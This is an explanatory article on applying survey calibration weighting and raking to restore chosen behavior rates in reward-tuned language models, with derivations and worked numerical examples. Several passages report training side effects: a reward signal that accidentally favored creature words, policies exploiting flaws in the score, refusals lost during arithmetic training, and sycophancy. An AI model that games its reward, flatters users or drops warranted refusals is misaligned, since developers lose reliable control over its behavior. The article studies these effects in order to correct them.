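# Calibration weighting from survey statistics as a method for holding behavior rates in reward-tuned language models

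## Survey weights, reward-tuned models and behavior rates

Calibration weighting is a technique from survey statistics for correcting a sample whose makeup does not match the population. The statistician adjusts how much each respondent counts until the weighted sample reproduces some outside figure, such as the census count of people over 65. Many adjustments would do this, and calibration uses the one that changes the original weights least. National statistical offices use it routinely, and the standard formulation goes back to a 1992 paper by Jean-Claude Deville and Carl-Erik Särndal.

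Developers of language models face much the same problem as survey statisticians, with the model's responses in place of survey respondents. Training a model to score well on some reward also changes how often it refuses requests, voices doubt or agrees with the user. A developer may want to bring one of those rates back to a chosen level without disturbing the rest of what the model learned.

In machine learning, "calibration" usually means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Survey calibration instead concerns how often something occurs. A model could meet a requirement to express doubt in exactly 20% of its answers even if all of those answers were correct.

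### Design weights and margins

Surveys rarely give everyone the same chance of selection, because unequal chances can save money, improve precision, or bring in enough members of a small group. The design weight (d) is one over a person's probability of selection. Someone with a 1 in 1,000 chance gets a weight of 1,000 and represents 1,000 people. To estimate a total, the statistician multiplies each answer by its weight and adds the results. Haziza and Beaumont (2017) explain in *Construction of Weights in Surveys* that the average of this weighted total over all the samples the design could produce equals the true total, whatever the question. An unweighted count has no such guarantee if the answers are related to the chances of selection. The weights do not depend on the answers, so one set works for the whole questionnaire.

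Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* (2026) describes a sample of US addresses drawn from twelve strata, most of them defined by the ethnic and educational makeup of the neighborhood. Heavily Hispanic neighborhoods with little college education hold 1.4% of addresses but supplied 9.5% of the sampled households. The largest stratum, which contains all addresses not in the other eleven, holds 57.8% of addresses and supplied 42.2% of the sampled households. An address in the first stratum was therefore about nine times as likely to be selected as one in the largest, so its weight starts out about a ninth as large. Pew's starting weight also accounts for the number of adults in the household, since only one of them answers.

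Even with these weights, a sample's age or region shares will miss the census figures. This is partly chance, because design weights are right on average over many samples, but any single sample has too many people from some groups. The larger reason is usually that many people don't respond. Pew's contractor wrote to 19,860 households and got 5,511 completed interviews, a response rate of 30% after excluding bad addresses. About 36% of the respondents were 65 or older, based on counts in Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey sample sizes and margins of error* (2026). The true share is about 23% of adults, calculated from population shares in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Older Adults Outnumber Children in 11 States* (2025). Some of the surplus comes from the design, because an adult who lives alone is always the one chosen to answer, and older people more often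 live alone. The starting weight corrects for that part. The rest is presumably because older people are more likely to respond.

Statisticians call a known total or share for a single variable, such as the 23%, a margin. Haziza and Beaumont describe calibration as finding new weights "as close as possible" to the design weights, subject to the weighted sample reproducing every margin. If age is the only margin and all of Pew's respondents start with equal weight, multiplying each older respondent's weight by about 0.64 and everyone else's by about 1.2 brings the older share down to 23%. Discarding about 900 of the 1,967 older respondents at random would also bring it to 23%, but it would lose those people's answers and wouldn't keep the weights close to the original ones, as the first solution does.

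The new weights should stay close to the design weights because the design weights reflect how the sample was drawn. That information is what made the original estimates trustworthy. Weights that differ greatly from the design weights could match the age margin perfectly and make every other estimate unreliable.

Weighting to a single margin takes only simple arithmetic. Pew matches twelve sets of margins at once by raking, which repeatedly rescales the weights to one margin at a time. Most of the sets are cross-classifications, such as age by education, and one is the official turnout and result of the 2024 presidential election.

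### Policies, rewards and the KL penalty

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response y. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy, written π. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the prompt in statistical terms as a covariate and the response as an outcome drawn from a conditional distribution.

Developers first train the model to predict text and then fine-tune it on examples of good responses. The result is the reference policy, π0. In reward training, the model then generates responses, and the training algorithm makes those with high scores more likely. The scores may come from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses, or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is right. Reward training produces the reward-tuned policy,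 πr.

Without a constraint, the policy can drift away from sensible text and exploit flaws in the score, so developers usually subtract a penalty for distance from π0. They measure this distance by the KL divergence, KL(π‖π0), which is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under π to its probability under π0. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π gives more probability to responses that were unlikely under π0.

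A behavior rate is the average of a feature φ over a fixed set of prompts and the model's responses to them. The feature is a function that scores a response 1 if it shows the behavior and 0 if it does not. One example is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses.

The penalty protects such rates to a degree, but it limits only a single overall distance. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) states that the penalty bounds how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses automatic checks.) *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a sweep over penalty strengths in which a stronger penalty kept the policy nearer to the reference, and argues that it does so by discouraging all departures alike, including useful ones.

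The KL penalty is especially small for changes in rare behaviors. If a word goes from appearing in one response in 1,000 to three in 1,000 and nothing else changes, KL(π‖π0) rises by about 0.0013. A fall in the refusal rate from 90% to 73% adds about 0.115, roughly ninety times as much. The usual objective averages the KL over the training prompts, so a run on arithmetic problems penalizes changes in how the model does arithmetic but not changes in how it answers a request for help with a crime.

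### The goblin habit

In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" asked for the word to be included in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look alarming at the time.

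The creatures reappeared in GPT-5.4's responses, more often than before, and this time OpenAI saw where the mentions were concentrated. One of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT, "Nerdy", had instructions that asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so its rate of mentions per response was nearly 80 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT.

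The cause was a reward signal that OpenAI had been using to encourage the Nerdy style, which also rewarded mentions of creatures, though nobody had intended it to. OpenAI's staff compared how the signal scored different outputs for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, it favored the outputs with a goblin or gremlin in them.

That explains the goblins under the Nerdy instructions, but a third of the mentions came from elsewhere. When OpenAI tracked the habit over the course of training, mentions without the Nerdy instructions rose by nearly the same relative proportion as mentions with them, although the reward applied only with them. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred. It also describes a feedback loop: some rewarded responses contained the tic, model-written responses went into the data for later fine-tuning, and the next model picked the tic up from there. The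 fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 turned out to contain many goblins and gremlins, and a search turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tic words. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

OpenAI's evidence for the transfer is that two curves rose together, which is only suggestive. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested for transfer in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* with controlled experiments on two small open models. They trained each copy of a model to mention goblins under a single system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), using imitation and no reward. Copies trained under "You are a helpful assistant" also mentioned goblins under other prompts, but with some more distinctive training prompts, the habit mostly stayed under the prompt it was learned with. Across 120 trained models and four behaviors, a trained behavior spread less the further the training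 prompt had moved the model's internal state from its default (a correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other). The Nerdy prompt is far from neutral, so these results suggest it might have kept the goblin mentions from spreading much. The feedback loop therefore seems to be a bigger part of the explanation, though OpenAI's account does not separate its effect from that of direct spread between prompts.

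OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality, had already started training by then, and it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. For Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI resorted to a prompt instruction not to mention goblins, trolls, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

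These tools remove a source or forbid a word, but none is designed to produce a particular rate, such as the frequency of "goblin" before GPT-5.1. That hardly matters for goblins, but it matters a good deal for refusals and expressions of doubt, because a model that never refuses or expresses doubt is as bad as one that always does.

### Refusals lost to arithmetic

In the goblin case, the goblins had become part of what was rewarded. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) shows a behavior shifting under a reward unrelated to it, and the study includes a control.

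They copied a partly trained model with about a billion parameters and trained each copy further on a different batch of 500 million tokens (word fragments). One copy got ordinary educational web text. Another got safety text consisting of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those replies. Both were then fine-tuned identically to refuse harmful requests. After that, the web-text model refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text model 88.2%, and the two were similarly close on general ability and following instructions.

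Both models then received reward training on finding the greatest common divisor of two integers up to 1,000. Exactly correct answers earned a reward, and a KL penalty kept each model close to its fine-tuned version. Over three runs with different random seeds, both models went from almost no correct answers to nearly the same accuracy, 59.4% and 58.7%. The web-text model's refusal rate fell by 16.9 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for the safety-text model. On a second task, which required combining given numbers to reach a target, refusal rates fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points, respectively, again at equal accuracy.

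So a developer who watched the reward would have seen two identical runs, and would not have predicted the difference from testing the two models beforehand. The measurement is crude because it counts a response as a refusal if one of ten stock phrases (such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry") appears in the first 300 characters. But in a check on the same two models before and after another kind of training, a trained classifier agreed with the phrase list on 97–99% of responses.

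It is less clear how far this carries over to large models. The safety text made up about 1% of the safety-text model's training data. When Lu and colleagues trained a model that had already seen 4 trillion tokens on the same batch, the text's protective effect, measured there under preference training, shrank from about 9 points to about half a point. The gap between the twins may therefore be limited to small models. The web-text model's loss of 16.9 points is a separate matter, since it can be explained without the safety text. The safety-text model also had a drawback, as it refused more harmless requests after preference training.

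Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) report contrary evidence in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They tested models on five sets of harmful prompts before and after reward training on math and code. The share of harmful answers fell by about 3 percentage points on average after reward training, but rose by about 25 after supervised fine-tuning. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that KL-penalized reward training does not change the rate of safe answers if safety and task success are statistically independent in the reference policy.

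The two results conflict less than they seem to. Cho and colleagues counted harmful answers, while Lu and colleagues counted refusals. Lu's twins differed at most weakly on a harm classifier, even where their refusals differed widely. An average near zero can also hide large changes in individual models. On the largest of Cho's prompt sets, reward training lowered the share of harmful answers from 62.6% to 38% in one 7-billion-parameter math model and raised it from 9.9% to 15.7% in a 32-billion-parameter model. Neither shift was a goal of the training, and a developer has to deal with the shift in their own model whatever the average is.

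Adding another reward to correct one behavior rate can change a related one. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues that trained a model against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, by rewarding correct true-or-false verdicts. After training, the share of true statements that the model called false rose from 38.5% to 51.5%.

Under calibration, the developer names the behaviors and sets a target rate t for each. The calibrated policy π* is the policy closest to πr that meets those targets, so it keeps as much of what reward training taught as the targets allow. When KL divergence measures closeness, π* is an exponential tilt of πr, which multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that depends only on the response's features. Targets are harder to find than in a survey. Pew can look up the share of adults over 65, but somebody has to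 decide how often a model should refuse. The rate under π0 is an obvious candidate, and for Lu's two models it would be a little under 90%.

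## How a calibrated set of weights becomes a calibrated policy

Calibrating a survey and calibrating a language model match almost piece by piece:

| Survey | Language model |
|---|---|
| Sampled person | Possible response y to a prompt x |
| Design weight d | Probability of the response under πr |
| Whether the person is over 65 | Feature φ: whether the response is, say, a refusal |
| Margin (23% are over 65) | Target rate t (5% are refusals) |
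| Calibrated weight | Probability of the response under π* |
| The person's other answers | Everything else about the response |

The second row pairs a design weight, which is one over a probability of selection, with πr(y|x), which is itself a probability. This works if we treat every response the model could give as already in the sample, with weight πr(y|x). Nobody can list all those responses, so in practice a developer draws some of them from πr. Likely responses are then drawn more often, so each draw starts with the same weight, as in a survey that gives everyone an equal chance of selection.

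Deville and Särndal (1990), in *Calibration Estimators and Generalized Raking Techniques in Survey Sampling*, showed that for a broad family of distances the calibrated weight has the form d·F(λ·φ), where d is the person's initial weight, φ lists the person's known characteristics, and λ holds one number per margin. The chosen distance determines F, which is the exponential for raking. The statistician finds λ by requiring the weighted totals to equal the margins, so there are only as many unknowns as margins, even in a sample of thousands of people.

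### Deriving the tilt

Suppose the developer has a fixed set of prompts, where prompt x makes up a share ρ(x) of the set. The calibrated policy is the π that minimizes the average of KL(π‖πr) over these prompts, subject to the constraints that the average of φ equals t and the response probabilities for each prompt sum to one.

Lagrange's method is to attach a multiplier to each requirement, λ for the target and μ(x) for the sum at prompt x, and then set the derivative with respect to π(y|x) to zero. After a common factor of ρ(x) cancels, this leaves

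log(π(y|x)/πr(y|x)) + 1 − λ·φ(x,y) − μ(x) = 0,

and solving for π(y|x) gives

π*(y|x) = πr(y|x)·exp(λ·φ(x,y)) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of πr(y|x)·exp(λ·φ(x,y)) over all responses to x, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. With several behaviors, λ·φ is the sum of each feature times its own multiplier. The minimum is unique because KL divergence is strictly convex and the requirements are linear.

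Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, give this result for a language model that writes without a prompt. Berger, Della Pietra and Della Pietra (1996) had already derived the version with a context in *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Natural Language Processing*, for problems such as predicting how an expert would translate the English word "in" into French from the words around it. They started from a uniform distribution over the candidate translations, whereas calibration starts from πr.

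The formula leaves λ open. To find it, the developer maximizes

D(λ) = λ·t − Σ ρ(x)·log Z(x),

which mathematicians call the dual of the original problem. The slope of D is the target minus the rate that the tilted policy would have, so D is flat exactly where the rate is right. D is also concave, so an algorithm that keeps going uphill can't get stuck on a false peak. The height of the peak equals KL(π*‖πr), the smallest change that meets the target. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, prove this for a single distribution, as long as the target lies strictly inside the attainable range. For a target of exactly 0% or 100%, λ runs off to infinity, and π* simply drops the responses on the wrong side and rescales the rest.

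Berger and colleagues also show that when the targets come from data, maximizing the dual is the same as fitting the tilt by maximum likelihood. So if a developer takes the targets from π0, the calibrated policy is the tilt of πr that makes responses drawn from π0 most probable.

### Raising refusals from 2% to 5%

Suppose a model refuses one request 2% of the time, and the target is 5%. Refusals have to become 5/2 = 2.5 times as likely, and all other responses 95/98 = 0.969 times as likely. In a sample of 1,000 responses, the 20 refusals then count as 50 and the other 980 as 950.

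The tilt multiplies the odds of refusal by exp(λ), so exp(λ) = 2.5/0.969 = 2.58 and λ = 0.947. For one yes-or-no feature with starting rate p and target rate t, Smith and colleagues give the general formula λ = log[t(1−p)/((1−t)p)]. The divergence KL(π*‖πr) is 0.05·log 2.5 + 0.95·log 0.969, or 0.016 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The dual gives the same value: Z is 1.0316, and 0.947 × 0.05 − log 1.0316 = 0.016.

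Every refusal gets the same factor of 2.5. If half of the model's refusals are curt and half come with an explanation, each kind rises from 1% to 2.5%. In general, two responses to the same prompt with equal features get the same factor, so their relative probability is the same as under πr. The same is true of survey weights in poststratification, which is calibration to the sizes of non-overlapping groups. Deville and Särndal show that everyone in a group then gets the same adjustment, for any distance that depends only on the ratio of new weight to old. The factors 2.5 and 0.969 would therefore be the same under any such distance.

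This protects what reward training taught the model, but it also means calibration doesn't improve the refusals, so a model that refuses rudely will be rude more often.

A policy could also reach 5% by raising curt refusals from 1% to 4% and leaving the explained ones at 1%. Its divergence from πr is 0.026 nats, which is 0.010 more than necessary, and 0.010 is exactly its divergence from π*. Khalifa and colleagues state the general rule, known as the Pythagorean identity. For every policy c that meets the targets,

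KL(c‖πr) = KL(c‖π*) + KL(π*‖πr).

The identity holds because log(π*/πr) equals λ·φ − log Z(x), which has the same average under every policy that meets the targets on the same prompts. Developers can use the identity to check how far a trained model is from π* without having π*. If the model meets the targets, its KL from π* equals its KL from πr minus the peak of the dual. If the targets are π0's own rates, π0 also meets them, so replacing πr by π* reduces the divergence from π0, KL(π0‖·), by exactly KL(π*‖πr).

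The same λ applies to every prompt. For a yes-or-no feature, the tilt adds λ to the log-odds of the behavior on each one. A λ of 0.947 raises a refusal probability from 2% to 5%, from 50% to 72%, or from 98% to 99.2%. The probability therefore changes most on requests where the model was least decided. The tilt doesn't change the order of the prompts by refusal probability, so if the model is more likely to refuse a harmless chemistry question than a request for help with a burglary, it will still be more likely to do so after calibration to a single overall refusal rate.

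### The prompt mix is also a margin

Berger and colleagues treat Z(x) as a normalizing constant, one for each context. It can also be interpreted in survey terms. Suppose the responses to all prompts are pooled into one sample, in which each response y to prompt x starts with the weight ρ(x)·πr(y|x). Requiring probabilities to add up to one for every prompt then means requiring the responses to x to keep a total share of ρ(x). This share is a margin, like the share of people over 65 in a survey, and its multiplier under raking's distance is −log Z(x). This reading is an inference from combining the two papers' formulas, and neither paper draws it.

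A test set might contain equal numbers of harmful requests and harmless questions. If the model refuses 80% of the harmful requests and none of the harmless questions, its overall refusal rate is 40%. To reach a target of 45%, a developer who pools the responses and ignores the prompt mix would count each refusal 1.125 times and every other response 0.917 times.

However, responses to harmful requests now make up 54% of the weighted sample. The weights raised the refusal rate partly by making harmful requests more common, which a policy can't do because users choose the prompts. A policy with the response probabilities implied by these weights would refuse 83% of harmful requests. On the real mix of prompts, its overall refusal rate would be 41.5%, an increase of 1.5 percentage points rather than the five the developer wanted.

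Weights that keep the mix of requests fixed count each refusal 1.125 times, each answer to a harmful request 0.5 times and each answer to a harmless question once. The model then refuses 90% of harmful requests, which brings the overall refusal rate to the intended 45%. The correct λ is 0.81, but the pooled calculation gives 0.20. It also understates the divergence from the original model, at 0.005 nats instead of 0.018, because it lets the mix shift, which requires less divergence than changing the responses.

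This problem doesn't arise when each prompt has its own target, because the developer can then calibrate the weights for each prompt separately. Smith and colleagues do this to balance male and female characters in children's stories, setting a separate target for each profession. To hold a single rate across many prompts, the developer must always meet at least two sets of margins, one for the behavior and one for the mix of prompts.

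### Correcting afterwards or constraining during training

So far πr could be any policy. If it is the exact optimum of reward training, it maximizes average reward minus β·KL(π‖π0), where β sets the strength of the penalty. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak et al., 2022) proves that this optimum is proportional to π0·exp(r/β), where r is the reward. So reward training is itself an exponential tilt, with the reward as the feature and 1/β as the multiplier. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* calls the result the "reward-tilted reference", and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for an agent's whole sequence of states and actions.

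Putting this expression for πr into KL(π‖πr) gives

β·KL(π‖πr) = β·KL(π‖π0) − (average reward under π) + a constant,

where the constant is the same for every π. Among policies that meet the targets, the one closest to πr is therefore also the one with the highest reward minus β·KL(π‖π0). In theory, a developer who corrects the model after reward training gets the same policy as one who imposes the targets throughout.

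Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, already proved a version of this for a lower bound, such as an average safety score of at least b. They show that the constrained optimum is a tilt of the reward-aligned policy, and that the developer can train for safety first and reward second with the same result. The identity above extends this to targets that the policy must meet exactly, for which λ can also be negative. Wachi and colleagues note that their theorem needs the KL penalty, because the proof uses exp(a+b) = exp(a)·exp(b).

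Calibrating with multiplier λ has the same effect as adding a bonus of β·λ to the reward whenever the feature is present. With β = 0.1, raising refusals from 2% to 5% takes a bonus of about 0.095 per refusal. When there is a KL penalty, some fixed bonus produces the desired rate, but the developer has to compute it because it depends on the target and on everything else the policy does. Korbak and colleagues write that reward maximization cannot express a requirement such as "50% of responses", because it scores one response at a time. That is right if there is no KL penalty, since a bonus then pushes the behavior towards all or nothing.

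The experiments match the theory only roughly. Wachi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for helpfulness and then for safety, and also in the reverse order, with GPT-4 as the judge. The two orders mostly gave comparable models but differed noticeably in some settings. They suspect that the model could not represent the optimum or that training did not reach it. Their stepwise models also did better on both helpfulness and safety than models from Safe RLHF, a method that imposes the safety constraint during reward training. Both methods should reach the same optimum, so the difference presumably comes from how well each one optimizes, and perhaps from how each one learns what counts as safe.

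Real reward training often stops well before the optimum, but πr is still the optimum for the reward β·log(πr/π0), provided the two policies allow the same responses. Calibration preserves this implied reward, which can differ from the one the developer wrote down and includes whatever the model picked up by accident. If OpenAI had calibrated refusals in one of its models that mentioned goblins too often, and set no target for creature words, the model would still have produced most of those mentions.

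### Where the likeness ends

A statistician can cut one respondent's weight from 1,000 to 640 without changing that respondent's answers or anyone else's weight. A language model does not store a separate probability for each response. It computes all its probabilities from one shared set of parameters, so training that makes refusals more likely on one prompt can change the responses to any other prompt.

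Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the network may be unable to represent π* exactly, but they expect a sufficiently flexible model to come close. Behavior on prompts outside the fixed set is a bigger problem, because the targets don't cover it. In the same children's-story experiment, they trained one small add-on to a 9-billion-parameter model to balance the sexes across a list of professions, then tested six professions that were not on the list. Four became significantly more balanced and two became less balanced. Similarly, Lu and colleagues' models lost refusals while learning arithmetic, even though an arithmetic reward would not change how the model handles harmful requests at the exact optimum. In the formula for that optimum, a reward that is the same for every response to a prompt does not change the distribution of responses to that prompt.

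Rejection sampling is the closest counterpart to survey weighting, and it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The developer draws responses from πr and discards some of them at random. To raise the refusal rate from 2% to 5%, the system keeps every refusal and keeps any other response with probability 0.969/2.5, or about 39%, drawing again after each discard. The output then follows π* exactly, but each response takes 2.5 draws on average, which is a lot of computation for a change of three percentage points.

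### Why stay close to the starting point?

Statisticians stay close to the design weights because those weights make estimates right on average. The probabilities in πr lack this property, since they are just what training happened to produce. Staying close to πr therefore needs a different justification, and researchers disagree about what it is. They have mostly debated the question for π0 and the KL penalty in reward training, but their arguments also apply to πr.

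Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat π0 as a prior belief, exp(r/β) as evidence and the optimum of reward training as the posterior. Without the KL penalty, they argue, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They call this distribution collapse and consider it a flaw in the objective, because a language model ought to produce a range of responses. They also argue that KL minimization accounts for the success of the usual recipe, since reward maximization degenerates without a KL term, while the method of Khalifa and colleagues minimizes a KL divergence rather than maximizing reward and still works well. They acknowledge that their account is preliminary. It does not explain why reward grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence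 during training, and it offers little help in choosing settings such as β.

Other alignment researchers regard the penalty as a practical tool. They think the best action isn't random, so a good enough reward should often produce a deterministic policy. In their view, a developer who wants ten different answers should reward variety directly, and the web text that π0 learned from isn't special. Staying near π0 is useful because it keeps the model exploring and prevents its responses from changing faster than the reward model can keep up with. If that is the reason, almost any method of limiting change should work. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the Bayesian reading but supports the claim that the method matters little, observing that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance.

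Defenders of the Bayesian reading answer that the reward may never be good enough on its own. A prior learned from human writing then helps, because the reward model only has to score text that resembles what people write. They also argue that the original distribution matters more for some uses than for others. A system that acts in the world may need only the best action, but much of the value of a model that predicts or supplies knowledge comes from that distribution.

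Both camps can accept a small correction to πr, either because πr holds information worth keeping or because big changes are risky. They would disagree more about the randomness that calibration leaves in place. If the best action is not random, it makes little sense to refuse the same request 5% of the time. A 5% refusal rate makes sense across many requests, if the model reliably refuses the right ones. A single overall target does not make refusals reliable in this way, because the tilt only shifts the odds of refusal that πr already gives each request. Separate targets for harmful and harmless requests would get closer, but someone would have to classify the requests.

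## Raking: matching one margin at a time

Meeting one target on one prompt takes a single rescaling. Two targets are harder because the behaviors are often correlated across responses, so correcting one rate changes the other. Raking corrects each rate in turn and repeats until the rates stop changing. *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting* (Barratt, Angeris and Boyd, 2020) calls it the most common iterative algorithm for weighting a sample to several margins. Many public pollsters use it as their standard method.

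### Doubt and agreement

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 responses from πr to a single prompt in which the user states an opinion. Doubt appears in 20% of the responses and agreement with the user in 60%. The developer wants doubt in 35% and agreement in 45%.

| | Doubt and agreement | Doubt only | Agreement only | Neither | Doubt rate | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 150 | 550 | 250 | 20% | 60% |
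| Doubt step | 87.5 | 262.5 | 446.9 | 203.1 | 35% | 53.4% |
| Agreement step | 73.7 | 310.1 | 376.3 | 239.9 | 38.4% | 45% |
| Doubt step | 67.2 | 282.8 | 396.9 | 253.1 | 35% | 46.4% |
| Agreement step | 65.2 | 290.3 | 384.8 | 259.7 | 35.5% | 45% |
| Limit | 63.6 | 286.4 | 386.4 | 263.6 | 35% | 45% |

The first doubt step multiplies the weight of every doubtful response by 350/200 = 1.75 and that of every other response by 650/800 = 0.8125. This brings doubt to its 35% target but also lowers agreement to 53.4%, because doubtful responses seldom agree with the user. The agreement step then multiplies the weights of agreeing responses by 450/534.4 = 0.842 and the rest by 550/465.6 = 1.181, which raises doubt to 38.4%, above its target. After the second cycle, the overshoot is much smaller.

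Raking converges to a weight of 1.272 for a response that both voices doubt and agrees, 1.909 for one that only voices doubt, 0.703 for one that only agrees, and 1.054 for one that does neither. Each weight is 1.054 multiplied by 1.811 if the response voices doubt and by 0.666 if it agrees. The logarithms of 1.811 and 0.666 are the multipliers, λ = (0.594, −0.406). The weights therefore have the form of an exponential tilt, and they meet both targets, so they are the weights of π*.

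The odds ratio between agreement and doubt is 0.1515 in every row of the table. The odds of doubt start at 50 to 550 among agreeing responses and 150 to 250 among the others. A doubt step multiplies both odds by the same factor, and an agreement step leaves them unchanged because it rescales both numbers within each pair equally. If reward training taught the model to drop its doubts whenever it agrees, raking preserves that link and changes only how common the two behaviors are. A drawback, which Si and Zhou (2019) point out in *Bayes-raking*, is that the preserved association comes from the sample, including its errors. With 50 responses in the smallest cell, a 95% confidence interval for this odds ratio runs from about 0.11 to 0.22.

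### A least-squares method that wasn't

W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan published the algorithm in 1940, in a paper on the least squares adjustment of a frequency table. They claimed that it minimized the chi-square distance from the original table, a kind of weighted squared error. According to Albertus and Berthet (2018), in *Auxiliary information*, Stephan noticed two years later that the claim was wrong and devised a modified algorithm that does minimize that distance. The 1940 paper contained the correct least-squares equations, as Deville and Särndal note, but raking doesn't solve them. For the table above, least squares would leave 72 responses in the first cell, while raking leaves 64.

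Proportional rescaling is the least-squares way to meet one margin when distance is measured from the weights just before that step, so the mistake is easy to make. But each step starts from different weights, and chi-square distances measured from these changing starting points don't add up to the distance from the original table, whereas KL divergences do.

Ireland and Kullback showed in 1968 that raking converges to the table with the smallest KL divergence from the original among all those with the required margins. Csiszár extended the result in 1975 to any linear constraints on a finite distribution, as Shi and Estep (2026), in *An iterative procedure for statistical calibration*, recount. Language models need that generality, since features can overlap in any pattern and a target may concern an average score instead of a yes-or-no behavior. (Targets of the form "at most 5%" need a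 modified procedure, due to Dykstra.)

Other fields kept rediscovering raking. Economists call it RAS, and machine learning researchers usually call it Sinkhorn's algorithm, after a 1964 paper. *On Sinkhorn's Algorithm and Choice Modeling* (Qu, Galichon and colleagues, 2023) traces versions of the underlying problem back to the statistician Yule in 1912. Because the method is the same, convergence results from all of these fields apply to raking.

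### Why it converges

Each raking step is a small calibration of its own. In a step that adjusts the doubt rate, the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one, KL(new‖old), is the sum of the divergence between the new and old doubt rates and the average divergence within the doubtful responses and within the rest. The target fixes the first part. Proportional rescaling makes the second part zero because it leaves the makeup of each group unchanged, so the total divergence is as small as the target allows. *Raking for Estimation and Inference in Panel Models with Nonignorable Attrition* (Franguridi, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation for continuous variables too. Mathematicians call such a step a projection onto the set of distributions that meet the target.

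The Pythagorean identity then applies to every step:

KL(π*‖before) = KL(π*‖after) + KL(after‖before).

So each step brings the distribution closer to π* by exactly the length of the step. In the example, KL(π*‖πr) is 0.0781 nats. The first doubt step covers 0.0609 of that, the first agreement step 0.0143, and the next two steps 0.0024 and 0.0004. Since the total is finite, the steps must shrink towards zero, and a step can only be tiny if the rate it corrects was already almost on target. With finitely many kinds of response, this is nearly the whole proof of convergence. Shi and Estep show that with infinite sets of outcomes, shrinking steps alone do not guarantee convergence, so their proof adds conditions that control the reweighting factors.

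Raking can also be described as maximizing the dual D(λ) over one multiplier at a time. With two behaviors, D(λ) is a smooth hill over a plane with one axis per multiplier. A doubt step changes only the doubt multiplier, moving parallel to its axis to the highest point on that line, where the doubt rate is on target. An agreement step does the same with the agreement multiplier. The multipliers start at (0, 0), move to (0.767, 0), (0.767, −0.338), (0.622, −0.338) and (0.622, −0.395), and eventually converge to (0.594, −0.406).

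Barratt and colleagues prove that raking is a form of coordinate ascent. Because the objective is concave and smooth, a point that is highest along every axis is the maximum. Each step raises the objective by KL(after‖before).

### How fast

After the first three cycles the doubt rate is too high by 3.4, 0.54 and 0.085 percentage points, so each cycle leaves about 0.16 of the previous error. Some error remains because the two behaviors are correlated. Near the limit, an agreement step that lowers agreement by one point raises doubt by 0.38 points. The doubt step that removes those 0.38 points then raises agreement by 0.16 points, which is what remains of the original error. The change in one rate per point of adjustment to the other is a regression slope, and the product of the two slopes is the squared correlation of the features at the limit, (−0.396)² = 0.157.

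Qu and colleagues prove the result for tables of any size, where the second-largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the limit table replaces the squared correlation. *SinkSLOT* (2026) derives the same kind of rate by differentiating one full cycle, following work by Soules and Knight. These rates describe late cycles and depend on a limit that the developer doesn't know in advance. An older bound by Franklin and Lorenz holds from the first cycle and depends only on the starting table. Here it gives 0.193 per cycle, which is close to the actual rate, although *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) describes the bound as often "quite pessimistic".

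Raking works less well when behaviors are strongly correlated. Suppose that 190 of 1,000 responses both hedge and contain the word "might", 10 only hedge, 10 only contain "might", and 790 do neither. Both rates are 20%. If the developer asks for 22% hedging and 18% "might", the error shrinks by only a quarter per cycle. The final weights are also extreme. To change each rate by two points, responses that hedge without "might" need a weight of 4.2, and those that contain "might" without hedging need a weight of 0.22. Si and Zhou cite a survey with the same problem, in which age and school grade were both margins. The adjustment factors varied a great deal even though no single margin was far off.

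Raking can take more cycles when there are more constraints. Shi and Estep reweighted simulated epidemics until they matched the spread of COVID-19 case growth across 113 US counties in each of five successive weeks, which took 79 cycles. A synthetic test with seven constraints and a deliberately bad starting distribution took 425 cycles, though the distribution was in roughly the right place within the first few.

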